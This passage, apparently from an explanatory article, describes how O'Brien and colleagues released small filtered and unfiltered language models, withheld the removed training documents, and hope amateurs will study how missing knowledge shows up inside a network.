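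Amateurs could study some of these problems without releasing anything dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models but withheld the documents they had removed. They hope other researchers will use the models to study how a lack of knowledge shows up inside a network. Each model is small enough to run on a home graphics card. Amateurs could also partly check their findings, because it is public which models were trained on the removed documents.
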